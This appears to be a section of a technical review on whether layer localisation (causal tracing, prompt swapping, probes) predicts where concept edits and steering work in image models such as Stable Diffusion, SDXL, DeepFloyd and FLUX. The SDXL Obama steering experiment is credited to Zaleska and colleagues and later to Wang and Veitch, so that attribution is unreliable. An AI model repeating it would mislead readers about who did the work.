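### Edits at selected and rejected layers of image models

Among studies of image models, the causal tracing study of Stable Diffusion comes closest to testing edits at every layer. Tracing had found a single causal state in the text encoder, at the first of its 12 self-attention layers. Basu and colleagues used DiffQuickFix to edit each of the 12 layers in turn and averaged the results over objects, styles and facts. The CLIP score between the generated images and the original concept fell only when they edited the first layer. After edits to any other layer, the score stayed high and the images looked much like the unedited model's.

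This is a clear success for localisation, although both results may partly reflect how early the layer is. A change at the first layer, whether it restores a concept or replaces one, passes through the rest of the text encoder, while a change at the last layer has no later layers to pass through. A fair comparison across layers also has to adjust the penalty in the editing formula for each layer. The same penalty allows less change where the input vectors are short, so an edit there can fail because it was too weak.

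Tracing was a much worse guide to where to edit the denoising network. It would have ruled out most of the cross-attention layers there, because they could not restore any attribute on their own, yet closed-form edits to those layers' keys and values work.

Zaleska and colleagues compared steering selected layers of SDXL with steering random ones. The prompt "a photo of the USA president" usually produces Donald Trump, Barack Obama or Joe Biden. They trained probes to separate Obama from the others, chose the best 20 of the 70 self-attention layers, and steered 100 pictures towards Obama. The last column gives the CLIP similarity to the original pictures.

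| Layers steered | Pictures steered successfully | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| 20 with the best probes | 83% | 0.893 |
| 20 random layers | 51% | 0.932 |
| All 70 | 91% | 0.779 |

Selecting layers clearly helped. Steering every layer succeeded slightly more often, but changed the rest of the picture much more and severely damaged the images at high strength. The random layers preserved the originals best, probably because steering them had less effect. Finding the set with the best compromise would require varying the strength for each set and comparing success at the same similarity to the original. Staniszewski and colleagues made this kind of comparison for music and found that steering the located layers worked best.

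In Wang and Veitch's SDXL experiment too, the probes both chose the layers and supplied the steering vectors, so the gap between 83% and 51% may partly reflect the quality of the vectors. Training the best possible vector for each set of layers would separate the effect of the layers from that of the vectors. It would also help to know how many of the pictures already showed Obama before steering, and how much the result varies between random sets of layers. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SANA, the comparisons consist of example pictures. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, steering the three layers with the worst probes caused severe distortions.

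The prompt-swapping study gives some indirect evidence that localisation predicts where edits succeed. People rated the effect of the swaps on a five-point scale, and 62% of ratings were 4 or above for OpenJourney, 58% for Stable Diffusion 1, 50% for SDXL and 43% for Stable Diffusion 2. OpenJourney and Stable Diffusion 1.5 are also the models where LocoEdit weakened styles most. But four models are too few to establish a pattern, and the older ones may have had stronger styles to remove.

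### DeepFloyd

DeepFloyd is the clearest case of localisation without a successful edit. Swapping the prompt at a few neighbouring layers could change styles and facts, but LocoEdit produced incoherent pictures when it changed those layers' weights.

Basu and colleagues blame the two-way attention in DeepFloyd's T5 encoder, which can leave essential information about the artist in tokens that LocoEdit doesn't edit. They suspect that editing all the tokens instead would make the model lose a lot of other information.

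In T5, tokens in the prompt "a house in the style of van gogh" attend strongly to later ones. This confirms that information can flow in both directions between tokens, but not that this flow matters for the style.

If the explanation is right, the location may be correct and the edit badly designed, as with the longer answers in LLaDA. A simple check would be to edit each of the other groups of layers in DeepFloyd. If all those edits failed in the same way, the location would not be the problem. Alternatively, DeepFloyd may have no fixed location to edit, since the effective layers varied with the prompt. A weight edit changes the same layers for every prompt, including prompts where the model relies on other layers.

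### Comparisons that are missing

Basu and colleagues conclude that editing the located layers is better than editing all of them. As evidence, they show example pictures in which editing every layer gave the wrong object or person for some prompts, but they give no success rates. The comparison also changes both which layers are edited and how many. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, editing all 16 layers alters eight times as many matrices as editing two, so any harm may come from the amount of editing rather than the location.

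Comparing LocoEdit at all 15 pairs of neighbouring layers would avoid this problem. LocoGen already gives every pair a localisation score, and a closed-form edit takes about a second, so generating the pictures would take most of the time. The comparison would give a rank correlation like the one in the five-layer example, and would show how much worse edits work at the top-ranked pair than at the best pair.

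Fine-tuning studies have a similar gap. Zarei and colleagues mainly compare training selected blocks with training the whole model, so the benefit may come from training fewer blocks. The lettering study has a better control, because it also trained other groups of three neighbouring layers.

*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) applied LocoEdit to two newer models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX. These models have no fixed text embedding to swap, so the paper replaced LocoGen's search with another way to choose layers. Using 100 ordinary captions, it set the keys and values to zero in three neighbouring attention layers at a time and chose the three layers where this lowered the CLIP score most. These were layers 18 to 20 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 1 to 3 in FLUX.

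This procedure finds layers that matter for following prompts in general. The layers that matter most for Van Gogh may be different, so the success or failure of edits to the layers found this way can't test whether concept localisation works. Zarei and colleagues' two-pass version of prompt swapping would allow a concept-specific search in FLUX.

A useful control also has to measure damage, since edits at two layers may remove a concept equally well but differ in how much else they change. When Park and Jo chose their editing layers, they left the preservation of other facts out of the ranking, because the windows that preserved other facts best were often those where the edit had barely taken effect.

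### When the edit copies the experiment

Localisation should predict editing best when the edit does nearly the same thing as the experiment that found the layer. LocoGen and LocoEdit are a good example. Let $W$ be a key or value matrix in the chosen layer, $c$ the vector of "Gogh" and $c^*$ the corresponding vector from a neutral prompt. Prompt swapping changes the layer's result from $Wc$ to $Wc^*$. LocoEdit keeps $c$ but looks for new weights $W'$ such that

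$$W'c \approx Wc^*$$

For that token, the edited layer therefore computes from the original prompt roughly what the unedited layer computed during the swap. If the swap removed the style, the edit probably will too. The swap can't predict the edit's side effects, because it affects only one prompt, while the new weights also apply to other words.

Prompt swapping is an imperfect predictor of whether LocoEdit removes a style, because swapping replaces the vectors of all the tokens and LocoEdit targets only one. Suppose a layer receives 1 unit of a style from "Van" and 4 from "Gogh". Swapping removes all 5 units, and editing "Gogh" leaves 1. If each word supplies 2.5 units instead, swapping still removes everything, but the edit leaves half. Two-way attention in T5 could spread a style across tokens in this way, which would make swapping a poor predictor.

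DiffQuickFix also resembles the tracing experiment it is based on. Tracing restores the output of one self-attention layer at the last subject token, and DiffQuickFix changes that same output.

Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing predicts editing success in GPT-J better when the editing task resembles tracing. Besides inserting false facts, they erased facts, strengthened them, and trained the model to give the answer it had given for a noisy subject. In Fact Forcing, the task closest to tracing, the model received a noisy subject and the edit had to make it give the true answer. With fine-tuning as the editing method, the tracing effect explained an extra 3% of the variance in success on this task, compared with about 1.5% in the other experiments. Erasing or strengthening facts brought no such increase, so the noisy input seems to have made the difference. Even in Fact Forcing, the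 choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing effect did.

The small gain suggests that something else also matters, perhaps how tightly the method constrains the edit. DiffQuickFix and LocoEdit copy an output that the model already produces for another prompt, so the edit fails if that output has little effect at the chosen layer. ROME and fine-tuning instead use gradients to search for any change that produces the desired answer, so they can succeed at a layer that normally contributes little. Wang and Veitch's results fit this explanation, since the choice of heads mattered for the simple vectors but much less for the trained edits.

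In some image and audio models, localisation has been a better guide to steering than to trained edits. Zaleska and colleagues' probes predicted the better place for steering more reliably than the better place for fine-tuning. In the music model Ace-Step, the located layers were the best choice for steering but not for Concept Sliders, a trained edit.

The lettering study is an exception, because its edit was trained and the location still mattered a great deal. Perhaps the small LoRA matrices in the wrong three layers had too little influence on the letters for training to help. One could test the effect of freedom in Stable Diffusion 1.5 by editing each pair of cross-attention layers twice, once with the closed-form formula and once by training the same key and value matrices. If freedom is what matters, LocoGen's scores should predict the results of the closed-form edits much better than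 those of the trained edits.
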